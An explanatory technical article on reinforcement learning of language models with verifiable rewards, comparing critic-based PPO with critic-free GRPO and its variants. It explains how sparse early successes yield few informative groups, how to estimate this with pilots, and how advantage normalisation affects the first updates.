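# Exploration risk in early reinforcement learning of language models without a learned critic

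## How a language model learns from its own attempts, with and without a critic

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on answers the model has written. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Developers use it after ordinary training on text, mainly to make the model better at mathematics, programming and other work whose results a machine can check. A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this way without first having it imitate worked solutions. The model's first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

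The procedure depends on successes, so when correct answers are rare at the start of a run, most updates have nothing to reinforce, and the few successes have a large influence on training. The severity of this problem depends partly on how the training method determines whether an answer did better than expected. One approach trains a second network, a critic, to predict the reward while the answer is still in progress. Another compares several answers to the same prompt, without a critic. Yang, Jiang and colleagues observed in their survey of the field, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), that critic-free methods dominate current practice.

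### One training step

A training step begins with a prompt, such as a competition problem. The language model, called the policy, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far. The software samples a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches the length limit. The complete response is called a rollout. Appending a token involves no chance, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

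A program then checks the rollout and gives it a score, called a verifiable reward, which is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The pass rate of a prompt is the probability that one rollout passes this check. Intermediate tokens normally receive no reward, so a response of 10,000 tokens gets only one score.

Taken raw, that reward is a crude guide. A correct answer to a prompt with a pass rate of 95% is no surprise, while a correct answer at 5% is worth reinforcing strongly. Training therefore subtracts a baseline B, an estimate of the expected reward, from the actual reward R. The difference is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the tokens of the answer more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. The update follows the average, over rollouts, of

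Σₜ (R − B) · ∇ log π(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

where π is the policy's probability and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would raise it fastest. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, set out why the subtraction does no harm. As long as B does not depend on the token chosen, its contribution averages to zero, because the probabilities of all tokens sum to 1 and cannot rise together. A good baseline removes noise and leaves the average direction of the update alone.

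Developers usually add restraints on how far an update may go. They generate rollouts in bulk and take several updates from each batch. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 portions for 16 updates, so by the last portion the policy was no longer the one that had written the answers. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this drift by clipping. Their method, PPO, tracks the ratio ρ between a token's probability now and its probability when the software sampled it, and maximises

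min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gains nothing further once it is 20% likelier than at sampling time, and a token with a negative advantage gets no further push once it is 20% less likely. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no restraint.

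The limit is relative to a token's starting probability, so it allows rare tokens a smaller absolute increase. The objective stops rewarding increases beyond 1.2% for a token that starts at 1%, and beyond 60% for one that starts at 50%. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) lists this uneven treatment among the weaknesses of PPO for language models.

The other common restraint is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the model at the start of training. DeepSeek estimates the divergence as q − log q − 1, where q is the reference policy's probability for the sampled text divided by the current policy's. This estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. When training DeepSeek-R1-Zero,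 DeepSeek multiplied it by only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 updates. Liu and colleagues omit the penalty. They argue that it exists because a learned reward model is accurate only near the text it was trained on, and that a rule that compares final answers doesn't have this limit.

### Two ways to get the baseline

In PPO the baseline comes from a critic, which predicts the final reward from the prompt and the response so far (together, the prefix). When rewards are 0 or 1, the prediction, V, estimates the chance that an answer beginning this way will be correct. The critic learns alongside the policy by reducing the squared error between its predictions and a target computed from the rewards.

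Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, turns the successive predictions into an advantage for each token. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, start from the prediction difference at each step:

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at token t, Vₜ is the prediction just before that token and Vₜ₊₁ the prediction just after it. The discount γ shrinks later rewards, and language-model training usually sets it to 1. For every token but the last, δ is then simply the change in the predicted chance of success. For the last token it is the actual reward minus the final prediction. The advantage adds up the present and later differences with shrinking weights:

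Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0, a token's advantage is just its own δ. At λ = 1, with γ also at 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving R − Vₜ, the actual reward minus the prediction at that prefix. Schulman and colleagues show that the estimate at λ = 1 is noisy but correct on average, however poor the critic is. Lowering λ reduces the noise but lets the critic's errors bias the update. They consider bias the worse problem because more samples reduce noise but not bias.

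GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, keeps PPO's clipping and discards the critic. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in 2024 for mathematics. The software samples G rollouts for the same prompt, which form a group, and gives rollout i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in the rollout receives this same number. The group mean replaces only the prediction the critic would make at the prompt, before any of the answer is written. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRPO-λ* that the mean is a biased estimate of the expected reward at any later point, when the tokens already written may have made a correct answer more or less likely.

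### Eight answers through both routes

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to one prompt and four are correct. The mean reward is 0.5, and so is the standard deviation, which *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as √(k/N · (1 − k/N)) for a group with k correct answers out of N. GRPO therefore assigns +1 to every token of the four correct answers and −1 to every token of the four wrong ones.

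PPO treats each answer separately. The table shows one correct and one wrong answer, each shortened to four tokens, with invented critic predictions.

| Answer and token | Prediction before the token | PPO, λ = 1 | PPO, λ = 0 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +1 |
| Correct, 2 | 0.4 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +1 |
| Correct, 3 | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +1 |
| Correct, 4 | 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +1 |
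| Wrong, 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 | −1 |
| Wrong, 2 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Wrong, 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong, 4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 |

The two methods give nearly the same result at the first token. A critic that correctly predicts 0.5 for the prompt gives an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5 at λ = 1, which is what GRPO gives before dividing by the standard deviation. The methods differ more at later tokens. The wrong answer goes wrong at its third token, where the predicted chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.1. At λ = 0, that token gets most of the penalty and the promising first token gets a small positive advantage, whereas GRPO penalises all four tokens equally. The critic therefore assigns credit more precisely if its predictions are accurate, but inaccurate predictions can lead it to reward or penalise the wrong tokens.

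GRPO also requires more rollouts per prompt, because it uses all eight answers to compute a baseline for this one prompt. A working critic supplies a baseline for a single answer, so the same eight rollouts could have covered eight different prompts.

### Variants of the group baseline

In RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), the advantage of one answer among k is its reward minus the mean of the other k − 1 rewards. *Back to Basics* (2024) uses this formula for language models and credits earlier work from 2019. In the group of eight, a correct answer has three correct answers among the other seven, so its advantage is 1 − 3/7, or about +0.57. For a wrong answer, four of the other seven are correct, so the advantage is 0 − 4/7, or about −0.57.

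Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, which uses the reward minus the full group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, giving +0.5 and −0.5. It equals RLOO up to a constant factor, 8/7 in this case. It also drops GRPO's division by response length, which spreads a wrong answer's penalty over its tokens. Under that division, a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens receives a quarter of the penalty per token that one of 1,000 does, so training pushes the policy towards longer wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters both ways, GRPO's responses kept getting longer after the reward's growth had slowed, and Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter.

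Dividing by the standard deviation is more debatable, and it directly affects runs with few successes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the division as giving larger advantages to very easy and very hard prompts than to evenly split ones. This is misleading about the group as a whole, because only the rare success or failure gets a larger advantage. With one success in eight attempts, the success gets +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38, so the average size is 0.66, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. The division does give lopsided prompts more weight than they get in Dr. GRPO, which omits it. It multiplies the advantages by about 3 when one attempt in eight succeeds and by 2 when the group is evenly split.

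For large groups, and ignoring clipping, GRPO is equivalent to maximising 2 arcsin √p instead of the pass rate p, a result that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) builds on. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. A small gain in pass rate therefore counts about five times as much on a prompt with a 1% pass rate as on one with a 50% pass rate. This could help a run that starts with low pass rates, since it directs effort to the hard prompts, but it also increases the contribution of a single lucky answer.

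### Why developers dropped the critic

The most obvious reason for dropping the critic was to save memory. The critic is typically as large as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes, and it must also be trained. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO has to keep the policy, the reference policy and the critic in memory, while GRPO keeps only the policy and the reference policy. A run without a KL penalty can also drop the reference policy.

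Critics were also hard to train for this work. A critic has to use a partial answer to predict a reward that arrives only at the end. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this gets harder as responses grow longer, because a reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the opening of an answer is a poor guide to its outcome. Parthasarathi and colleagues add that the policy is already well trained when reinforcement learning begins, but the critic is not. Developers often initialise the critic from a reward model, which was built to score finished responses, so the critic has to learn during the run to predict how well this particular policy will do.

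DeepSeek's own comparison makes the choice between PPO and GRPO look less clear-cut. On MATH, a set of competition problems, with a model of 16 billion parameters, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but came close to it at λ = 1. This is probably because of how GAE weights the differences it sums. At λ = 0.95, the last difference, the only one that contains the actual reward, has a weight of about 0.6% in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier, so nearly all of the training signal for that token comes from the critic's estimates. The result covers only one task and one model, but it gives more support to dropping the critic for convenience and to save computing resources than to the claim that critics cannot work. In 2026 several groups, including Qi and colleagues, brought critics back with new training recipes.

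### Exploration and the risk in it

In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying actions without yet knowing how good they are. Yang and colleagues trace exploration in these methods primarily to the random sampling of tokens, so a language model mostly explores by chance. The update formula sums only over sampled tokens. An answer that was never sampled may still gain or lose some probability, because the model uses the same weights for all answers, but the update contains no information about whether that answer was right.

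Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are at a given point:

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. Developers can increase variety by sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities, or by adding an entropy bonus to the objective, which has been an option in PPO since 2017. Neither guarantees useful variety, because a model can word the same failing approach in many ways and still have high entropy.

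What a policy samples can also depend on details that have little to do with its mathematical ability. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on five mathematics benchmarks before any reinforcement learning. It averaged 38.2% when they gave it only the question and 0.0% when they added the instructions used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A model can sometimes recover from such a poor start. They also trained a smaller model from the same family, whose initial averages ranged from 7.9% to 33.1% depending on the prompt format. Every version reached about 40% when trained on suitable questions, but the model with the worst format plateaued at a lower score when the questions were too narrow.

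"Exploration risk" has no standard definition. Here it covers two dangers. The first is that the policy finds no successes. If every answer in a group fails, the mean reward is 0 and every advantage is 0, so the group contributes nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. The advantages are also 0 when every answer succeeds. A critic does not necessarily solve this, because it learns from the same rewards, and a long run of zeros trains it to predict zero.

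The other danger is that the policy finds a few successes and learns their incidental features. A correct answer may contain a detour, an odd turn of phrase or two errors that happen to cancel, and GRPO gives these the same positive advantage as the step that solved the problem. Such features differ between answers and tend to average out over many successes, but they may not over three or four. Once the policy has shifted towards them, it samples fewer of the alternatives that could have corrected the shift.

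"Early" has no agreed boundary either. It means roughly the first tens to few hundreds of updates, a small part of a long run such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, which took 10,400. Each of those updates used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the first hundred used about 51,000 answers. DeepSeek sampled these in bulk, in only six or seven rounds, so the policy had only six or seven chances to produce something new.

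## Estimating before the run how many groups will carry a signal

A group gives GRPO a signal when it contains both a success and a failure. How often this happens depends on the pass rate and the group size. Developers can measure the pass rate and choose the group size, so they can estimate the share of useful groups before training.

### The chance that a group is informative

Suppose each rollout on a prompt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All G rollouts in a group succeed with probability p^G, and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Every other outcome is a mixture, so

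P(informative) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) derives the same expression and shows that it peaks at a pass rate of 50%. The table gives its value for some lower pass rates.

| Pass rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 25% | 90.0% | 99.0% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

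When successes are rare, p^G is negligible and the probability that a group is informative is close to G × p, as long as that product is well below 1. In a batch of 128 prompts, each with a pass rate of 1% and a group of eight answers, the policy generates 1,024 answers, of which about ten are correct. About ten groups are then informative, and the other 118 provide no signal. The number of informative groups can vary by chance between roughly four and sixteen from one batch to the next, and about 96% of informative groups contain a single success.

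The expected number of successes depends only on the number of rollouts and the pass rate, so larger groups do not increase it. If the same 1,024 rollouts form 16 groups of 64, the expected number is still ten. Nearly half the groups are informative, but that is fewer than eight groups.

Informative groups also differ in how much they contribute. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that, for a group of G answers with k correct, GRPO's update equals the average ∇ log π of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones, with the difference multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. One correct answer among eight therefore still produces a sizeable update, but one of the two averages then comes from that single answer.

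### Why the average pass rate misleads

The formula can overestimate the share of informative groups if it uses a model's average accuracy and pass rates differ between prompts. With groups of eight and an average of 25%, it gives 90%, which is right if every prompt has a pass rate of 25%. But if half the prompts have a pass rate of 0 and the other half 50%, the average is the same and only about 50% of groups are informative.

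When pass rates vary, using their mean always overestimates the probability of an informative group. That probability is a dome-shaped function of the pass rate p, so its average over the varying pass rates is lower than its value at their mean. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove this with Jensen's inequality in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*.

In practice, far more groups are uniform than the formula predicts. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, collected 24,998 groups of eight answers from a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. The mean reward was about 0.26, for which the formula predicts 9% uniform groups, but Xin counted 65%. Differences in difficulty between problems can produce such a gap by themselves. Errors by the checker may add to it, since Xin found that they cluster within groups. In a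 training run with groups of four, Nie and colleagues expected 32% uniform groups from the model's initial accuracy of about 25%, but 69% of the 800 logged groups were uniform, most of them all wrong.

### Running a pilot

A better estimate needs the pass rate of each prompt, which developers can measure in a pilot. They draw a random sample of training prompts, have the untrained policy answer each one many times, and plot how many prompts fall at each pass rate. With 200 prompts and 64 rollouts each, this takes 12,800 rollouts, about as many as 12 or 13 training steps with 128 groups of eight. By comparison, *What Broke & Why* describes a failed run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps, because the model could not do the task at all and every group was uniform.

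The pilot has to use the same temperature, length limit, checker and prompt format as the planned run. The prompt format alone can reduce a model's score to zero, as Liu and colleagues' test showed.

For a prompt with c successes in n rollouts, the simplest estimate puts c/n into the formula, but this slightly overstates the share of uniform groups. An unbiased alternative considers every group of size G that one could pick from the n rollouts:

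estimated share = 1 − C(n − c, G)/C(n, G) − C(c, G)/C(n, G)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b exceeds a. The first fraction is the share of possible groups without a success, and *ROAM-GRPO* (2026) uses it to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Subtracting the second fraction removes the groups without a failure. For groups of eight, one success in 64 rollouts gives an estimate of 12.5%, and two successes give 23.6%. The average of these estimates over all sampled prompts is the expected share of informative groups at the start of the run.

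A pilot gives a better estimate for the whole set of prompts than for any single prompt. A prompt with no successes in 64 rollouts may still have a pass rate of up to 4.6% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate 31% of groups of eight would be informative. Developers who discard every prompt with no successes will lose some that the model could have learned from.

The few successes are worth checking by hand, because the same formula applies to a checker's mistakes. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calculates that if the checker misjudges 2% of answers at random, 15% of groups of eight correct answers will look mixed, rising to 34% if it misjudges 5%. Wrongly accepted answers matter more early in training. If a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, a prompt the model can never solve looks the same as one with a pass rate of 1%, and training will reinforce whatever got those answers accepted.

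### Choosing prompts and a group size

*DRIFT* (2026) suggests, as a working rule, choosing prompts for which at least 80% of groups are informative. With groups of eight, this selects prompts with pass rates between about 18% and 82%. The rule uses rollouts efficiently, but it excludes the hardest prompts, which may be the ones developers most want the model to learn. Developers would have to retest those prompts as the model improves.

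The public dataset Big-Math illustrates the trade-off in choosing a group size. It contains 215,608 mathematics problems, each with the number of times Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, solved it in 64 attempts. These counts can serve as a pilot, at least for that model. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* uses the counts to calculate the share of uniform groups at several group sizes. The last two columns below apply those shares to a fixed budget of 1,024 rollouts.

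| Group size | Uniform groups | Informative groups per 1,024 rollouts | Rollouts in informative groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 105 | 420 |
| 8 | 44% | 72 | 573 |
| 16 | 32% | 44 | 696 |
| 32 | 23% | 25 | 788 |
| 64 | 17% | 13 | 850 |

Larger groups waste fewer rollouts but cover fewer prompts. They also give a fuller update on hard prompts. At a pass rate of 5%, groups of eight produce on average 54% of the update that a very large group would, and reaching 95% takes 69 rollouts per group. At a pass rate of 50%, 11 are enough. Small groups therefore suit a set of prompts that are mostly of middling difficulty, and large ones make sense when the prompts that matter are hard and the budget allows it.

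These estimates apply only to the policy used in the pilot. As the policy improves, hard prompts start to provide a signal and easy ones stop because all their sampled answers are correct, so the share of groups that carry a signal needs to be measured again during the run.

### Uniform groups and final accuracy

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whether this share matters for the outcome. It defines the advantage collapse rate as the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.000001. When rewards are 0 or 1, this is the share of groups in which every answer receives the same reward. He, Sun and colleagues trained six models on 500 mathematics problems with groups of eight, and the average rate ranged from 28% for the largest model (14 billion parameters) to 45% for the smallest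 (0.5 billion). They describe these figures as shares of training batches, although their formula counts groups.

They also compared 245 configurations, combining five model sizes, seven levels of problem difficulty and seven group sizes. For each one they averaged the collapse rate over the first 100 training steps and set it against the final accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. Higher early rates went with lower accuracy, and a straight line accounted for 62% of the variation (R² = 0.617):

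final accuracy (%) = 51.4 − 29.6 × early collapse rate

This makes the rate a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show that uniform groups caused the poor results. Small models and hard problems produce more uniform groups, and they would lower scores anyway. The main experiments suggest how much model size matters by itself. The largest model had a collapse rate of 0.28, for which the line predicts an accuracy of about 43%, but it reached 72.5%. The smallest had a rate of 0.45 and reached 24.6%, compared with a prediction of about 38%.

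Experiments that change one setting at a time give better evidence about cause, and they show that a lower collapse rate does not always bring higher accuracy. When He and colleagues raised only the sampling temperature, from 0.1 to 1.0, the collapse rate fell from 0.46 to 0.08, but accuracy peaked between 0.3 and 0.5. Mixed groups are evidently of limited use if they come from more careless answers. When they raised the group size from 2 to 8, the collapse rate fell from 0.52 to 0.20 and accuracy rose. Their remedy, which adds artificial reward values to the calculation for uniform groups, also improved accuracy.

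Nie and colleagues found a much larger effect of group size. They trained a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters for 200 steps on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With groups of four, accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 28.4%, averaged over seven runs. With groups of eight, it reached 81.7%. Larger groups also mean more rollouts for each prompt, which could explain some of the difference. But in another set of runs, they kept groups of four and gave every correct answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, so that uniform groups also contributed to training. Accuracy then reached 73.8%, which is good evidence that uniform groups can stall a run.

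How far the result carries over is less certain. Older and smaller Qwen models score well above 80% on GSM8K, so the low starting score probably reflects the format of the answers more than errors in the mathematics. The stalled runs may therefore have failed to learn the answer format, which is an easier task than learning the mathematics.

The data from He and colleagues also suggest that pilot estimates can be misleading. They chose their 500 training problems because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved them 30% to 50% of the time. At such pass rates, at most 6% of groups of eight should be all wrong or all correct. Yet when they trained that same model, 40% of groups were uniform, with 24.8% all wrong and 15.2% all correct. Learning could explain the all-correct groups but hardly the all-wrong ones. Perhaps the selection used different sampling settings, or so few attempts per problem that many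 problems landed in the chosen range by luck. Testing the selected prompts with fresh rollouts before training would reveal either fault.

### Why a critic cannot replace missing successes

If comparisons within a group so often come out empty, a critic might seem the obvious remedy, since it can give a nonzero advantage to a single answer. An older theorem shows the limits of this. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, studied the expected gradient, which is the update one would get by averaging over unlimited rollouts. They proved that for any prompt

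size of the expected gradient ≤ 6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output in tokens, γ measures how strongly a change in the weights can move the model's raw token scores, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. If nearly all answers earn the same reward, σ is close to zero and so is the gradient, however poor that reward is.

For rewards of 0 and 1, σ is √(p(1 − p)), and the bound turns out to be loose. It falls only by a factor of three between a pass rate of 50% and one of 1%. A direct calculation gives a sharper result. In the average of R · ∇ log π, wrong answers drop out because their reward is zero, which leaves

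∇p = p × (average of ∇ log π over the correct answers)

The average on the right cannot exceed a limit set by the network and the length of the answer, so the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the pass rate.

Subtracting a baseline does not change this gradient. Razin and colleagues extend their theorem to PPO with the true expected reward as its baseline, which is what a perfect critic would predict at the prompt, and the same bound applies at the start of each round of updates. The theorem does not cover every update. With λ below 1, an inaccurate critic can produce a large update on a prompt without successes, but that update reflects the critic's errors. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the update for large groups shrinks roughly in proportion to √p instead of p, but it still vanishes as p approaches zero.

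Razin and colleagues separated this effect from bad luck in sampling by using small classifiers with so few possible outputs that they could compute the expected gradient exactly. They first trained each model to favour certain labels, then, for some examples, rewarded only a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning did not reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, even though the exact gradient included the reward for every label. Supervised training on the correct labels succeeded quickly. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least as fast as 1/σ² with reinforcement learning, but only as ln(1/σ) with supervised training. At a pass rate of 0.1%, 1/σ² is about 1,000 and ln(1/σ) is about 3.5.

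Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested the extreme case with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters. The task was to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model never produced a correct path. One of the methods they tried, VinePPO, has no learned critic and estimates the chance of success at intermediate points by sampling continuations from them. Every continuation failed, so every estimate was zero and no step looked better than another. A method that rewards progress and one that encourages varied answers also failed. On a graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model's initial success rate was about 20%, all the methods worked, and VinePPO's better credit assignment let it learn in fewer updates than Dr. GRPO.

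A change in the training data finally solved the hard task. When half the examples were graphs with five branches of five nodes, which the model could sometimes solve, it also learned to solve the larger graphs. A learned critic might be able to apply what it learned from easier prompts to partial answers on harder ones, which VinePPO's estimates cannot do, though it would still need successes somewhere in the training set.

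### Training without any reward

*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict all this. It describes training models on their own answers without checking them. "Latent learning" refers to experiments in which rats that had explored a maze without food found their way quickly once food appeared. In the unrewarded stage, every token of every answer gets an advantage of +1, and the rest of GRPO is unchanged, including clipping, the KL penalty and the division by response length.

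Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks rose for all six models tested. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained the most, rising from 23.0% to 64.4% on GSM8K. After a further stage of normal training with rewards, the models averaged 0.4 to 3.1 points more than models trained with rewards throughout. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so differences this small are hard to distinguish from luck.

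Xiong and colleagues also prove that the unrewarded stage cannot reduce performance, assuming that the better a token is, the more its probability under the policy has risen relative to the reference policy. At the start of training the two policies are identical, so the assumption holds trivially, but their formula for the updated policy then returns the same policy. After that, nothing in the procedure distinguishes good tokens from bad ones, so there is no reason to expect the assumption to keep holding.

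The improvement may have a simpler source, the division by length. A constant advantage, like a baseline, contributes nothing on average without this division, but dividing by length gives the tokens of short answers more weight, so the contributions no longer cancel. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the average first update after each round of sampling then acts like a reward for short answers. This could help a model whose answers run until they hit the length limit or make the result hard to find.

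The starting scores fit this reading. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored about half as high on GSM8K as a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability was holding it back. There is less evidence that models gained abilities they lacked. Three of the models initially solved no AIME 2024 problems, and they still solved none at the checkpoint with the best average score after the unrewarded stage. If the checkpoint is chosen for its AIME 2024 score alone, two of the three solve one or two of the 30 problems.

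The vanishing-gradient theorem concerns updates that follow the reward, so none of this conflicts with it. A training stage without reward may be worth trying when the failures in a pilot look like unfinished or badly formatted answers. A second pilot after that stage would show whether it had increased the number of informative groups.

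## What sparse groups do to the first updates, and the signs of a failing run

### One success in eight

When pass rates are low, nearly every informative group contains exactly one success. GRPO gives the success an advantage of √(G − 1), where G is the group size, and gives each failure −1/√(G − 1). In a group of eight, the success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. In a group of 64, the success gets +7.94 and each failure gets −0.13. Moving from groups of eight to groups of 64, with the same total number of rollouts, therefore triples the weight of a lone success.

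The earlier example had a batch of 1,024 rollouts in groups of eight, with a pass rate of 1% and ten successes in ten different groups. For that batch, the table compares GRPO's advantages with PPO's at λ = 1, assuming the critic predicts 0.01 throughout.

| Rollouts | Number | GRPO | Dr. GRPO (no division by the standard deviation) | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 10 | +2.65 | +0.88 | +0.99 |
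| Failures in a group with a success | 70 | −0.38 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Other failures | 944 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |

The ratios between the values in each column matter more than their sizes, because much PPO code rescales advantages across the batch, and Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the update. All three methods strongly reinforce the ten successes, so a critic does not protect a run from a lucky answer. The critic mainly changes how failures are penalised. PPO gives all 1,014 failures a small penalty, each with 1/99 of a success's weight. GRPO penalises only the 70 that share a group with a success, each with 1/7 of that success's weight.

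*TRiMS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more briefly, measures a group's influence by the sum of its squared advantages. Under GRPO, this sum equals the group size, G, for every informative group. In an evenly split group of eight, each answer contributes 1 to the sum, but a lone success contributes 7 of the total 8. *TRiMS* links this concentration to unstable training when tight length limits make most answers fail. It proposes dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which reduces the influence of a few sparse groups among richer ones. But if every group is sparse, the batch's standard deviation is small too. In the batch above it is about 0.10, so a lone success would get an advantage of +8.9.

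Clipping gives little protection in the first update after sampling. No token's probability has changed yet, so the update uses the full advantage.

Every token of the lone success also gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that a lucky guess earns the same final-answer reward as a rigorous proof. If a model properly solves a problem once in 200 attempts and guesses the right number once in another 200, half of its successes are guesses. They also note that an answer with 100 correct steps followed by a mistake in the final step earns nothing. Under GRPO, all 100 correct steps are penalized with an advantage of −0.38 if another answer in the group succeeds.

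### When dividing by the standard deviation helps

The evidence that dividing by the group's standard deviation is harmful is mixed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* points out that training with or without the division has the same end point, a policy that solves every prompt. The division only changes which prompts get the most weight along the way. Whether that helps depends on what the differences within a group represent.

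*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. It proves, for a simplified policy, that a prompt's expected reward curves less sharply when nearly all its answers earn the same reward, so training can safely take a larger step there. The division produces that larger step. In this analysis, dividing multiplies the bound on the remaining gradient by 2.5 times the average standard deviation, so the bound improves whenever that average is below 0.4. At a pass rate of 1%, the standard deviation is 0.10 and the bound shrinks to a quarter.

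On this account, sparse prompts should benefit most. But the proof assumes exact gradients, so it leaves out the main problem with a lone success, which is that an answer can gain weight by luck. The experiments are consistent with this concern. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the division improved results mostly in the middle of training, especially on harder prompts, and Ge and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients can weaken the benefit early on. With 7 billion parameters, they found no statistically clear difference.

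*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested the early phase directly, with a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. After 80 steps, standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy, and Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs. Dr. GRPO's lead of 0.3 to 1.8 points is about the size of the difference between its two runs. This is evidence against a large early effect in either direction, although the model started at about 18% accuracy, where many informative groups contain several successes.

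The reliability of the reward matters more. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise. If the answers in a group are about equally good, most of the spread in their rewards is noise, and dividing by that spread turns tiny random differences into full-size advantages. If the reward is reliable, the division amplifies real differences. The division made little difference on mathematics with error-free rewards of 0 and 1.

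The division sometimes strengthens a weak signal. *ToolRL* (2025), which trains models to call software tools, adds a reward for correct format to one for correct content, and credits normalisation with making such training more stable. *GDPO* (2026) tested training without the division on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Averaged over five runs, the model used the correct format 76.3% of the time with the division and never without it, while tool-calling accuracy was almost the same (30.2% and 29.3%). The division probably improved formatting because differences in format reward were small compared with differences in content reward, and it scaled them up to a similar size in groups where only the format varied.

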